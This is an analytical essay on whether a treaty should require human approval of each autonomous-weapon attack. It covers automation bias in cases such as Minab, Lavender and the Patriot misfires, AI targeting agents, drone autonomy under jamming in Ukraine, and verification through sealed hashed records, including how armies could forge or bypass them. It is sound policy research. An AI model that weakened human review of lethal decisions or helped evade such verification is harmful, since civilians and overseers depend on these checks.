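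The objection applies to treaties too, because a protocol that Russia and the United States refused to join would not bind them either. Supporters of a treaty have to rely on its effect on other states and on stigma, which took years to build against landmines. Non-binding measures, such as expert commentaries and promises to use appropriate judgement, are quicker and may improve the conduct of armies that already want to obey the law, but they are unlikely to make much difference to armies that don't.

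## Whether an operator's approval would be a real decision

Even a binding rule that every army obeyed would achieve little if operators approved whatever the software showed them. If the software mistakes a bus for a military target, the operator's review saves the passengers only if the operator notices the mistake. The evidence on how often people catch such mistakes comes from a few wartime disasters and experiments.

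### Automation bias

*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants, typically by accepting a recommendation without checking it. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) distinguishes two forms. In an error of commission, a person acts on wrong advice, for example by approving a strike on a bus that the software labelled a troop carrier. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert, for example by overlooking an ambulance beside the target because the software did not mark it. The opposite mistake, *algorithm aversion*, is rejecting correct advice.

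In *AI Is Already 'Amplifying the Destruction' of War* (Gault, 2026), Laurent Gisel of the ICRC says people trust machines more when tired, stressed or hurried, which he calls "exactly the situation in which soldiers are in". The problem is worse when people have little information. In *Algorithms of war* (2023), Stewart and Hinds argue that planners who did not work through a plan themselves are likely to have a limited understanding of the situation behind it.

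Reliable software can also make people less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. An operator who has correctly approved 500 targets has reason to expect the next one to be right, and will probably look at it less closely. As the software improves, fewer mistakes reach the operator, but the operator may catch a smaller share of them.

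### Air defence in 2003 and 1988

In 2003, American Patriot air-defence systems twice fired at coalition aircraft after misclassifying them as attacking missiles. According to Stewart and Hinds, an investigation found that "operators were trained to trust the system's software" and listed this as a major shortfall. Because the army had trained them this way, better discipline among individual operators would not have solved the problem.

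The Patriot case also shows a weakness in the usual exemption for missile defence. The illustrative clause lets a supervised weapon intercept incoming munitions without approval. If the software mistook an aircraft for a missile, the weapon could fire on the aircraft without approval, and the supervisor would have only seconds to notice the error.

The American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, wrongly overrode it. Requiring human approval can therefore add mistakes as well as remove them. Neither case shows how common either kind of mistake is.

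### Software-generated targets in Gaza

Israel's army used a program called Lavender in Gaza to search large databases of suspected fighters and recommend people as targets. Early press reports described operators approving these recommendations within seconds. Kahn and colleagues consider that description "likely incorrect", citing a later Washington Post investigation. They attribute the way the army used Lavender to how certain its commanders required a match to be.

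Each account implies a different remedy. If operators had only seconds to review each name, a treaty could require more time. But if commanders knowingly accepted a program that was often wrong, an operator could spend an hour on each name and still approve it under the army's own rules. A treaty would then also need to limit how much doubt commanders may accept, which a rule requiring a human decision for each attack does not do.

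### The school in Minab

The Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir, combines radar signals, satellite and drone images, intercepted communications and other data into one picture of the battlefield. In the 2026 war on Iran, it also identified the unit best placed to strike each target and suggested how to attack, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor 2026) reports that American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with Maven's help. That is an average of one target every 86 seconds. Reviewers may have had longer than that for each target, since several people could work at once and planners had chosen many targets before the war.

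On the first morning, 28 February, at least two missiles, allegedly American, hit an elementary school and the pharmacy next to it in Minab. Airwars (2026), a group that tracks civilian casualties, counts at least 157 dead, the vast majority of them children.

According to The Washington Post (2026), the New York Times had reported by March that a preliminary Pentagon investigation found the United States at fault for the strike on a school in Iran and pointed to outdated targeting data. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that former military officials blamed human analysts. The officials thought the site, a Revolutionary Guard compound, had probably come from a target list that the military had compiled over decades. Satellite images showed the walls and separate entrance added for the school, but analysts missed them. Reviewers would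 normally recheck such a target 24 to 48 hours before a strike, but with old information they would have had little reason to doubt it.

Later accounts described a larger role for the software. In September, International Business Times UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) described an unreleased Pentagon review that reportedly blamed outdated intelligence, cuts to staff working on civilian harm, and reliance on Palantir's system. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Maven had recommended the site. The article also reports that David Petraeus, a retired American general, believes a person made the final decision.

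O'Connor reports that, according to former officials, the AI systems used in the war largely worked as programmed. That could be true even if Maven recommended the school as a target, because software can work as designed and still pass on an out-of-date entry.

The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. The public therefore does not know who approved the strike, how long that person looked at the target or what was on the screen. According to The Decoder, the military missed a note identifying the site as a school. It is not known whether the note reached the person who approved the strike.

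If Petraeus is right, Minab shows that a person's approval can fail completely. It is weaker evidence against a rule like the illustrative clause, which also requires *current* information about the target, because reviewers working from old images would not have met that requirement. The school was not hard to find, since Albergotti notes that even a scan of Iranian business listings turned it up.

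Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, has since tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). This could help if the software compares the military's records with outside sources, but it would add little if the software and the reviewers rely on the same outdated database.

### What experiments have found

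Kahn and colleagues ran what they call the first direct experimental test of automation bias in a military population. In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point had seven or ten seconds to decide whether each aircraft they saw was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. An adviser, described as either an AI or a human analyst, then recommended an answer that was sometimes wrong, and the cadets could change their own answer. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 people aged 25 or under from nine countries, all with some university education, who had done the same task in 2022.

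In easier rounds, where participants could see enough to work out the right answer, cadets switched to the AI's advice about 8 per cent of the time when it was wrong, and the civilians about 18 per cent, after adjustment for differences such as age and knowledge of AI. As a share of all easier rounds with AI advice, right or wrong, these switches made up 3.9 and 9.0 per cent. Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as thoroughly tested as when they described it as still in testing. The description made little difference to how often the civilians changed theirs.

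Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials. This probably exaggerates their distrust. Kahn and colleagues say they counted only advice that contradicted a participant's first answer, but their totals are close to the number of *all* the easier rounds with AI advice. The 45 per cent may therefore include many people who kept an answer that the AI had confirmed.

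The results are encouraging for supporters of the protocol because they suggest that training may help, though the cadets also differed from the civilians in other ways. But the task was easier than approving a strike because participants committed to an answer before they saw the advice, whereas an operator often sees the software's label first. The survey also took a median of 12 minutes, so it could not show how people perform in the tenth hour of a shift, and it did not test errors of omission.

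Studies from other fields suggest that findings of automation bias depend heavily on who the participants are. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Five of the nine recruited online workers for tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Where experts did realistic tasks, the evidence for the bias was much weaker or absent. But Stewart and Hinds cite research in which false AI outputs made experienced radiologists' diagnoses less accurate.

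Taken together, these studies make it unlikely that trained operators would approve everything, but they don't show what share of wrong targets an operator would stop in combat.

### AI agents that prepare the decision

Davidovic (2026) argues in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* that even an attentive operator may have little left to decide. Her argument is about AI agents built on language models, which plan their own steps, use other tools and judge when they have finished. Suppose a commander tells an agent that one of several trucks is carrying a hostage and asks which one. The agent can choose which sensors to use, how to weigh conflicting reports, when the evidence is good enough and when to consult a person. By the time it names a truck, it has made most of the choices that determine the answer.

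Davidovic's minimum standard is that human judgement must help explain why a force struck one target and not another. She compares the operator to a prosecutor who charges an innocent man because a police officer left the man's alibi out of the file. The prosecutor signed the charge, but the officer's choice of what to include mainly explains the mistake. If an AI agent assembles the file, Davidovic considers a person's final sign-off "little more than window-dressing". She thinks watching the agent in real time would not solve the problem, because the agent processes too much for a person to follow without help from another AI.

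Part of this problem is older than AI. Commanders have always relied on evidence that other people selected, as the analysts' role in Minab suggests. But a commander can question an analyst about a doubtful conclusion, and a court can hold the analyst responsible. An agent can produce an explanation too, but the commander may have no way to tell whether it describes how the agent reached its answer.

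The prosecutor comparison also suggests giving the operator all the evidence, not only the agent's summary. An operator who can see a road through a live camera does not depend entirely on that summary and may notice that the target is a bus. An operator asked to approve a building from a list depends on it much more. Davidovic accepts that human involvement can reduce the risk from software that recognises targets for one-way weapons, which include loitering munitions. Her argument is therefore weakest for the weapons that the per-engagement rule is mainly meant to control, and strongest for systems like Maven if agents take over their analysis. She acknowledges that it is unclear how much armed forces use agents this way.

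She considers a ban on such agents unrealistic and instead wants better testing, some controls that no language model interprets, and limits on how far human judgement can be from the outcome. A drafter could add a duty to show the operator the main evidence against a target as well as the evidence for it, though an agent might still decide what counted as evidence.

### Time, information and the power to refuse

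Supporters of the protocol can reply that these problems are a reason to define approval strictly, not to give up on it. A treaty could require a minimum review time, current information from more than one source, and a real power to refuse. By comparison, the GGE's May 2025 text only called for states to reduce automation bias "as much as possible", as Kahn and colleagues note.

Stewart and Hinds support the demand for time. They cite an American drone strike in Kabul in August 2021 that killed ten civilians. The commander responsible said afterwards that his forces had not had time to study the "pattern of life", meaning who comes and goes around a target. No computer can speed this up, because it requires watching people go about their daily lives. But Stewart and Hinds add that extra time helps throughout the planning, not only at the final decision, when five minutes would not make up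 for a lack of earlier investigation.

A minimum review time would take fairly little labour for targets chosen in advance. Giving 1,000 targets five minutes each takes about 83 hours of work, or 11 people on eight-hour shifts. Half an hour each would take 63 people. Kahn and colleagues report that an American targeting cell in the 2003 Iraq war needed more than 2,000 staff, and that a unit using Maven later matched its performance with 20. An army could therefore use some of the labour it saves to check targets. A fixed minimum would be much harder to apply to a target that is about to fire or disappear.

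An operator's power to refuse a strike is hard to write into a treaty. If commanders judge operators by the number of strikes they approve, operators may approve doubtful ones. A protocol could forbid punishing anyone for refusing in good faith and require a record of every refusal. But a refusal rate of 1 per cent could mean that the operators were careless or that the software was nearly always right. Telling these apart requires knowing which targets the software got wrong.

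### An experiment that could settle the question

Researchers could find out by planting the mistakes themselves. They would need serving operators from several countries, working full shifts on realistic equipment. Suppose these operators reviewed 10,000 simulated targets chosen by software, 200 of them wrong. The researchers would assign them at random to work under one of four conditions:

- ten seconds per target, with only the software's label and one image
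- five minutes, with a live view, the original intelligence and a guarantee that refusing carries no penalty
- the same five-minute conditions, but operators record their own identification before they see the software's
- the same five-minute conditions, but an AI agent selects and summarises the intelligence

The main result would be the share of wrong targets that operators stopped, compared with the share of correct ones they refused. If operators with five minutes stopped 150 in every 200 wrong targets and those with ten seconds stopped 20, approval could be a real decision, but only under a treaty that specified the conditions. If both groups stopped about 20, the rule would be mostly a formality, and the ICRC's limits on targets, area and time would probably protect civilians better. Poor results among operators who saw only the agent's summaries would support Davidovic's argument.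 The researchers should also give the same targets to a second, independent program, because a person's approval is a less valuable safeguard if software catches more of the mistakes.

Kahn and colleagues recommend similar work with sergeants, mid-career officers and teams. Even a good simulation would leave out the fear and the real deaths, and armed forces might not publish embarrassing results.

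This design tests only whether operators can identify targets. Proportionality has no agreed right answer, but researchers could still test whether operators consider it. They could show some operators a strike with two civilians nearby and others the same strike with twenty. If approval rates barely differed between the groups, the operators would not be giving civilian harm serious weight.

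## What armed forces would give up

Reviewing an attack carefully requires time, a working link to the weapon and someone free to do it. Armed forces object that in battle they often lack at least one of these, because the enemy jams the link, an incoming attack arrives too fast for anyone to judge, or more targets appear than the operators on duty can look at. The best evidence on jamming comes from the war in Ukraine, where both sides do it constantly.

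### Jamming and the last kilometre

A drone closing on its target is usually low, far from its operator and near the enemy's jammers, which drown out its radio signal with noise. The link therefore tends to fail in the final seconds, when the operator needs it most. Autonomous navigation lets software finish the flight alone. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, from March 2025, estimates that it raised the share of successful strikes from around 10 to 20 per cent to around 70 to 80 per cent, though the strikes were not very precise. Kateryna Bondar, a CSIS researcher, thought Ukraine wanted AI guidance on at least half the drones it bought that year, up from 0.5 per cent, according to Breaking Defense (2025).

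Armed forces would keep most of this gain under the per-engagement rule, because a remote pilot still picks the target for most of these drones, as Kramer explained in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (2026), a report for the New York Times. An army that accepted the rule would give up letting software pick the target as well, and there is much less evidence about how much this adds.

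When software guides a drone through the last seconds of an attack, more time passes between the operator's approval and the strike. According to CSIS, software that once recognised targets from 300 metres now does so from about one kilometre on average in combat, and from two kilometres in ideal conditions. At 100 kilometres an hour, a drone covers 300 metres in 11 seconds, one kilometre in 36 seconds and two kilometres in 72 seconds. Locking on from farther away defeats more jammers, but it leaves more time for a bus to pull up beside the target after the operator last saw it clearly.

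Armies also use drones controlled through a thin fibre-optic cable, which carries video to the pilot and commands back and cannot be jammed. These make up 70 per cent of the drones Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth, according to Vivdych's *20% to 70%* (2026). Ukraine's military received 374,000 of them in 2025 and more than 92 per cent of that number again by April 2026, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine has delivered 92% of last year’s fiber-optic drone total to Front* (2026). The Atlantic Council says Russia's fibre-optic drones helped make Ukraine's position in the Kursk region unsustainable before its troops withdrew in March 2025. Because these drones have pilots, their success is evidence against the view that human control must lose battles.

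However, the fibre-optic cable makes a drone larger, heavier and slower, and in CEPA's *A New and More Deadly Drone on Russia's Battlefields*, Ukrainian soldiers complain of limited range and long preparation. One Ukrainian drone commander said that direct state supply met at most about a third of units' demand, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Drone shortages and severed links* (2026). The longest cables on record reach about 50 kilometres, according to RUSI's *Fibre-optic drones reshaped the war in Ukraine* (2026). Ukraine's Hornet attack drone goes much farther. France 24 examined 13 videos of its strikes, and nine showed attacks more than 80 kilometres from the front line, according to Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys*.

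Where a cable can't reach, an army can make its radio links harder to jam, for instance by switching frequencies faster than a jammer can follow or relaying signals through satellites. These fixes tend to work only until the enemy adapts.

A treaty could require a weapon to abort whenever it loses contact. That would protect civilians best, provided the weapon had somewhere safe to come down, but a single jammer could then protect every target within its reach. The illustrative clause is milder because it lets a weapon finish an engagement that an operator has already approved. Armed forces would give up little with a short-range drone that has locked on. They would give up something substantial with a munition that must search for missile launchers far behind the front, because the clause rules out the strike if the link fails before anyone has seen a launcher.

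### Ten drones near Bakhmut

Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a drone maker, told New Scientist in 2026 that Ukraine had sent ten quadcopters towards Russian positions near Bakhmut in 2024, with no link to an operator and instructions to attack what they found. Piloted drones later inspected the area and found that the ten had hit "a couple of soldiers, one truck", according to his account, which Tom's Hardware relays in *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026). According to UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?*, his statements are the only evidence that weapons of this kind have killed soldiers. His business interest in drone technology is a reason to treat them with some caution.

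Kokhanovskyy said, "Everything it sees will be killed". If that is accurate, the drones would have attacked a soldier with his hands up, or a medic, while an operator could have refused. But the ICRC's proposed ban on weapons that target people would also have prohibited the test, so the test supports that narrower rule as much as it supports requiring human approval of every engagement.

The test shows that drones nobody can contact can still find and kill an enemy, but not that they do so better than piloted drones. Using ten drones to hit two soldiers and a truck is not obviously impressive. But nobody has published how many Russians were there or what ten piloted drones would have achieved, so one academic went too far in concluding that the test must have shown the military value of keeping people in the loop.

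Ukraine's defence ministry still prohibits fully autonomous operation and requires a person to verify targets in the final stages, UNITED24 Media reports, although officials have talked to defence companies about relaxing the rules. So even while fighting for survival, Ukraine has kept something close to the per-engagement rule, at least on paper, though its practice looks looser. Mykhailo Fedorov, a former defence minister, said that Ukraine was testing systems in Crimea that select targets independently, according to Meduza's *NYT* (2026). George Barros of the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, says that the Hornet can also select its own target, even without a connection.

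### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026, a small Russian drone flew towards a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, hit a wall and exploded. It killed two men and Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student who was running away. Kramer reports that the operators had programmed the drone to fly to that station and, once close, choose its own target, most likely the propane tanks, which its software was trained to recognise.

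Ukrainian investigators found no antenna for contact with an operator. They found an Nvidia minicomputer, a type that costs a few hundred dollars, which held terrain images and targeting code that they could read. Meduza also reports that about six drones flew together without transmitting radio signals, and that Ukraine says Russia had been testing such drones in the city since May. The account depends heavily on Ukrainian officials and experts, but Nvidia confirmed the type of computer from photographs that Times reporters took of two other drones.

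The strike supports the demand for a link between the drone and a human operator. Someone watching through the drone's camera might have seen people running and steered away or aborted, but the drone had no antenna, so nobody could. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, adds that once a drone is out of contact, only what people put into it before launch is relevant to liability.

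The strike is weaker evidence that requiring human approval would have saved the three people. The drone seems to have failed at navigation, not at recognising its target. People had already decided to send it to a petrol station in a city, and local air-defence officials say that Russia was aiming such drones at civilian objects, including pumps and propane tanks. An operator under the same orders would presumably have approved the strike. Requiring a human decision can do little to stop a force that chooses to attack civilian objects, which existing law already forbids.

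The illustrative clause also leaves unclear what counts as the "target". If it was the petrol station, people chose it and the software only chose which part to hit, so Russia could argue that the clause did not require approval. If it was a propane tank, the software chose it and the strike broke the clause. A drafter could fix this by defining the target as the specific object the weapon aims at. But the clause might then also apply to an anti-ship missile that people fire at a particular warship and whose software aims at the engine room.

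### Forty targets in five minutes

Suppose drones searching a valley find 40 enemy vehicles within five minutes, and each needs its own approval. If a proper review takes 60 seconds, one operator can review five vehicles in five minutes, so the unit needs eight operators. If a review takes 20 seconds, one operator can review 15, and three operators are enough.

These figures assume that targets appear at a steady rate. If twenty vehicles appear at once, eight operators who each spend a minute per vehicle need three minutes to review them all, and the last four vehicles wait two minutes before anyone looks at them. By then they may have driven under trees. Avoiding such queues takes more operators than the average rate would require, and keeping just eight on duty around the clock takes 24 people working eight-hour shifts.

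An army could still supply enough reviewers. Forty ordinary piloted drones flying at once would need forty pilots, so using eight reviewers instead would keep most of the labour savings from autonomy. One approval can also cover several drones. Firstpost's *In a first, Ukraine's 3 AI drones decide when and how* describes three Ukrainian drones that flew towards one Russian position and coordinated with one another when to strike. If an operator had picked out the position, one approval would have covered all three. Russia is also trying to increase the number of drones each operator can control. The Institute for the Study of War cites a source in the Russian arms industry who claimed that AI lets one operator control several drones by switching between them as they cruise.

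The easiest way to cut staff is to shorten the review, and an army short of people will be tempted to cut it from 60 seconds to 20, even if the decisions get worse. A minimum review time in the treaty would prevent this, but it would also fix the number of people each army needs. Reviewers also need video from every target, so jamming is a bigger problem than staffing.

Autonomy may also save operators' lives. Kramer notes that drone pilots in Ukraine have become prime targets. The rule would allow reviewers to work far from the front, but only if their communications link worked over the longer distance.

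### A missile ten seconds away

Adding operators would let a ship review more missiles at once, but it would not shorten the review of each one, so it would not help against a missile ten seconds away. A 60-second review would end 50 seconds after the missile hit, and a 20-second review would end ten seconds after. Even an officer who could decide in five seconds would leave the ship's gun only five seconds to aim, fire and destroy the missile far enough away that the wreckage did not hit the ship.

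The usual reply is to exempt missile defence, as the illustrative clause does, and this seems right. The exemption would also address much of the numbers problem, because attack drones arriving in a swarm are incoming munitions too. It would be a sizeable exemption, since interceptor drones now account for nearly 30 per cent of aerial kills in Ukraine, according to UNITED24 Media. Some systems will not need it. Kokhanovskyy is building a battery of 64 interceptor drones that still needs people for now, but only at the last step, according to Small Wars Journal (2026).

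An exemption covering only attacks on munitions would not let a defender shoot down a reconnaissance drone, or a drone that drops a bomb and flies home, without human approval. Exempting attacks on all uncrewed aircraft would allow this, but the weapon would then have to distinguish uncrewed aircraft from crewed ones. In 2003, Patriot systems failed at the similar task of distinguishing aircraft from missiles.

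### Authorising strikes in advance

*Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt 2023) proposes an "advance control directive" for operations that move too fast for a person or are out of contact. It is modelled on the advance care directive, in which patients record which treatments they would accept if they later became unable to decide. A commander would likewise decide beforehand, without time pressure, what an autonomous system may do.

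The commander would work through possible situations in simulation with lawyers, technical specialists and others. They would slow down fast simulated operations to examine each decision, and speed up slow ones to avoid losing concentration. The resulting directive would describe the weapon and its weaknesses, the terrain and weather it is fit for, the missions and limits the commander authorises, and who is responsible for what. Once out of contact, the weapon would compare what its sensors detect with the situations in the directive and act only within those limits. It would keep a record and send it when communications resumed.

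A directive might authorise strikes on up to forty tanks of two named models in a valley between 14:00 and 14:05, with none within 200 metres of a building. Nobody would have to review anything during those five minutes. The commander would have approved a description of the targets rather than each attack, so the directive would not satisfy a rule requiring a human decision for each attack. It is closer to the ICRC's limits on target, area, time and scale, but also requires a rehearsal and a signature.

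Devitt's own comparison with advance care directives is discouraging. She acknowledges a wealth of evidence that they fail to improve the outcomes that matter, partly because a patient's condition changes in ways nobody planned for. Battles change faster than most illnesses, and the enemy is trying to make the plan fail. She replies that designers can limit a machine to the few functions for which planning works. In *Spotlight Panel on Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Conroy 2024), a talk she gave after changing her name from Devitt, she cites ships' close-in defence guns as an example of weapons that can be highly reliable within a narrow range of lawful behaviour.

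That reply is convincing for missile defence, where the range of lawful targets is narrow and the alternative is no decision at all, but less so for a search on land. In effect, the Bakhmut drones had a directive that set a boundary but no useful limit on targets, and the Zaporizhzhia drone had one that named a place and probably a type of object. Better directives would have specified when to hold fire, but the drones could have followed them only if their sensors could recognise a surrendering soldier or a running student. Devitt argues that any justified use of autonomous weapons should have a directive, though she doesn't endorse any particular use. This is a sensible minimum even for weapons that a treaty exempts from approval.

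### Whether the side that keeps the rule loses

All these objections stem from a fear of losing to an enemy that ignores the rule. Andrew Hoskins, who studies AI and war at the University of Edinburgh, told UNITED24 Media that a country facing an existential threat "will use whatever means possible". If so, a treaty would restrain only the states that choose to comply with it.

Elke Schwarz and Jessica Dorsey, writing in Asia Times, answer that an enemy's conduct does not release a state from its own obligations under IHL, and that keeping those obligations is part of what makes its use of force legitimate. They are right about existing law, but their argument doesn't settle whether a government should accept a new obligation. Before signing, a government may reasonably ask what it would have to give up.

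How much armed forces would lose depends mostly on how often the link fails before approval. Suppose drones needing approval and fully autonomous ones hit equally often once they attack. If jamming stops one drone in five before an operator can approve its target, an army needs 125 drones to make 100 attacks. A rich army could pay for that. If jamming stops nine in ten, the army needs 1,000, and the rule could decide the campaign. No public figures show where real operations fall in this range. Near the front, cables and automatic guidance in the last seconds probably keep the loss towards the low end. The loss is likely to be much greater for long-range searches, and for small armies that cannot replace their drones.

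Full autonomy also has military disadvantages. The force that launched the Bakhmut drones had to send piloted drones afterwards to find out what the first ones had hit. Schwarz and Dorsey, like the petitioner Jason Lo, fear automated escalation, which endangers the armies that own the weapons as well as civilians.

If both sides obeyed the rule, neither would face fully autonomous attacks, but it would still affect them unequally. It would favour the side with better jammers, because jamming would stop any strike the other side had not yet approved. It would also favour the side with more people to spare for reviewing attacks. An outnumbered country under heavy jamming, as Ukraine often is, could therefore lose more from the rule than its enemy. This seems to me a stronger objection than the claim that a side that broke the rule would gain an advantage, because better enforcement would not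 remove it.

Making the obligation reciprocal could reduce some of the fear of cheating. Many states that joined the 1925 Geneva Protocol reserved the right to use chemical weapons against an enemy that used them first. A state could join a protocol on autonomous weapons with a similar reservation, so that it would not have to wait for approvals while its enemy attacked without them. But civilians would lose the rule's protection because their own government had broken it, and a single accusation, true or not, might release both armies from it.

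## Whether compliance could be checked

If one army accused another of attacking without human approval, outsiders would find it hard to tell who was right. A software change can allow a drone that an operator once steered to choose its own targets, and the drone will look the same. The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence called arms control for such weapons "currently technically unverifiable".

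### A setting in the software

Gubrud and Altmann wrote *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013) for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics that wants to ban autonomous weapons. They observed that if a drone can already find, track and prioritise targets and needs only a person's "go" signal to attack, making it fully autonomous could be as simple as throwing a switch in the software. Kallenborn, in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger* (2025), likewise thinks autonomy may be "just a setting" on a remotely operated weapon.

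Older arms control relied on counting. The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe limited the numbers of items such as tanks, which inspectors could see. Sauer argues in *Stepping back from the brink* that this approach fails for autonomy because nobody can tell from the outside how much a weapon depends on human input.

A 1987 treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from the outside. Inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons their warheads gave off. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, point out that AI has no comparable physical signature. Researchers can partly analyse what happens inside a neural network, but their methods do not yet produce evidence that all experts would accept.

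Inspecting a weapon's software would not be enough to verify compliance. Gubrud (2014) notes in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?* that even well-documented code can be hard to interpret, and a state could deliberately obscure it. Armed forces would probably refuse such an inspection. Altmann (2024) concedes in *Verification Is Possible* that if they did allow one, they could load different software as soon as the inspectors left.

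A ban on all armed uncrewed vehicles would be much easier to check than a rule requiring human decisions, since inspectors could look for guns and bomb bays. But by Altmann's count, around 40 countries already have armed drones, and they will not give them up soon.

### How sealed records would work

Gubrud and Altmann therefore proposed checking individual attacks afterwards. Suppose an operator approves a drone strike on a vehicle, and witnesses later say that the vehicle was a bus and that the drone chose it by itself. Their scheme would work as follows:

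1. The operator and the responsible commander each have a personal code, perhaps held in a physical key, without which the weapon will not work.
2. The control station records what the operator sees, the operator's hands on the controls, and the commands.
3. Software turns this recording into a *hash*, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one bit of the recording. A "glass box", so called because its design is public, stores the hash and the time of the order to attack.
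4. A second glass box on the weapon records when it fires, with a hash of the weapon's own data. The control station also sends its code to this box.
5. Inspectors from a treaty organisation regularly collect the codes, while the state keeps the recordings.
6. If someone disputes the strike, the organisation asks for the recording and computes the hash again. If the new code matches the old one, nobody has changed the recording since the glass box sealed it.

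Altmann's 2024 version adds that the state would hand over a recording once it no longer mattered to the fighting, after some months but probably not much more than a year. The organisation could choose strikes at random or because something looked suspicious, such as a reaction too fast for a person, or a swarm that split into more groups than the available operators could plausibly control.

The scheme also needs a definition of approval. Gubrud and Altmann complain that American policy requires an operator to "select" targets without explaining whether this means moving a cursor onto a target or just saying "Go". They suggest requiring an unmistakable action to start each engagement, and another to select the target if there is any ambiguity. They also want commanders to have enough information to judge a target without relying on the machine's assessment. This requirement is stricter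 than the illustrative clause and would probably prevent a commander from approving a name or building that software had put on a list.

### What the records would prove

Suppose the recording of the bus strike matches its hash, the control station logged the order at 12:59:40 and the drone fired at 12:59:52. Investigators would know that someone gave an order 12 seconds before the shot and that the drone had been in contact with that control station. They could also see how long the operator looked at the vehicle and whether the picture was clear enough for the operator to recognise a bus. The public has no such information about the school in Minab.

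This is much more than an ordinary log would provide. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026), which deals with AI agents in general, explains that a log of actions cannot establish whether a person was able to intervene. That depends on whether the person had the authority and enough time to do so. The video would help show whether the operator had enough time, but not whether they had the authority to refuse. To help show that, a drafter could require the record to include the orders in force and the unit's earlier refusals.

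The recording would not show whether the operator thought about the decision. If the operator approved the strike after two seconds, investigators could reasonably doubt that the operator had thought about it, but an operator who looked at the screen for a minute may have been studying it carefully or may have been bored.

### What an army could forge or leave out

A hash protects a recording only after someone has made it. *AuditWeave* (2026), a design for tamper-evident records of AI-assisted work, acknowledges that such a system attests to what it recorded, not to whether the recording "faithfully reflected reality". An army could let its software choose every target and have an inattentive conscript press the button each time, or it could show the camera a staged scene. Because the glass box seals the recording at once, a forger would have to prepare the false version before or during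 the strike, which is much harder than editing the recording after a complaint. Forgery of this kind is easier than it was in 2013, though, because software can now generate convincing video.

The state also controls its glass boxes until inspectors collect the codes. *AuditWeave* warns that whoever controls the storage could alter a record and then recompute all the codes to match, unless someone outside holds a copy. Altmann suggests that states send codes to the organisation over a secure channel, which would help because it could cut the delay from months to hours.

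The simplest way to cheat is to fly drones that have no glass box, which keeps their strikes out of the system. Random checks would catch this only if investigators sampled strikes rather than codes, because an army that was cheating deliberately would not create codes for those strikes. If one strike in 20 lacked approval, a random sample of 100 strikes would have a better than 99 per cent chance of including at least one unapproved strike. To draw that sample, investigators would need an independent list of strikes, built from wreckage, witnesses and videos, and would have to work out which army was responsible for each.

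Jamming would also make honest armies look guilty, because the control station's code reaches the weapon by radio and may never arrive. A one-way drone also destroys its own glass box when it strikes. Altmann proposes that such a weapon send its data back just before impact, but that is when jamming is likely to be worst. The control station's recording would survive and could prove that someone approved a target, but not that the drone hit the same one. Altmann accepts that researchers still need to work out rules for these weapons and study cheating systematically.

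The scheme also dates from a time when armed drones were fairly rare and expensive. It would require states to register every remotely operated weapon and let inspectors examine its glass box. By 2025, as Kallenborn notes, Ukraine and Russia had built and fielded more than a million drones. Altmann calls the extra cost negligible compared with developing and maintaining the weapons. That is plausible for a large aircraft but doubtful for a drone that costs a few hundred dollars and flies once. Putting glass boxes only in control stations would be more realistic but would provide less proof.

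### Evidence from wreckage

Investigators do not always need the attacker's help. Kallenborn proposes examining downed drones for flight logs, images, software and parts. A drone that cannot receive commands was very probably autonomous, at least after launch, while one without a chip for running AI probably could not choose targets by itself. (The reverse does not hold, since a piloted drone may use such a chip to steer through its final approach.)

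Ukrainian investigators did much the same after the strike on the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, but that was an easy case because the drone had no antenna. If it had carried one, they might not have known whether anyone was using it. Kallenborn also warns that military drones may encrypt their data or destroy themselves.

Gubrud and Altmann expected large secret programmes to be discovered, because potent autonomous weapons would need extensive testing. This may still be true of a large swarm built to attack warships. The argument is weaker for small drones. Kallenborn notes that a simple autonomous weapon takes only basic programming skills to build, and that hobbyists have built paintball turrets that aim and fire by themselves.

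### Why states may refuse to share records

A recording of a strike shows what an army's sensors can see, how its operators work and how quickly they react. An enemy could use all of this information, and some of it would still be useful a year later. The recording may also show a war crime, so by releasing it the state could be handing over evidence against its own soldiers. Altmann leaves open whether states would release their records and considers political will the main obstacle.

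A treaty could presume a violation if a state failed to produce a recording. Without that presumption, a guilty state could delete the recording, and the hash would be useless. But the presumption would be unfair to an army whose control station had been bombed. States would probably insist on an exception for records lost in combat, which a guilty state could also claim.

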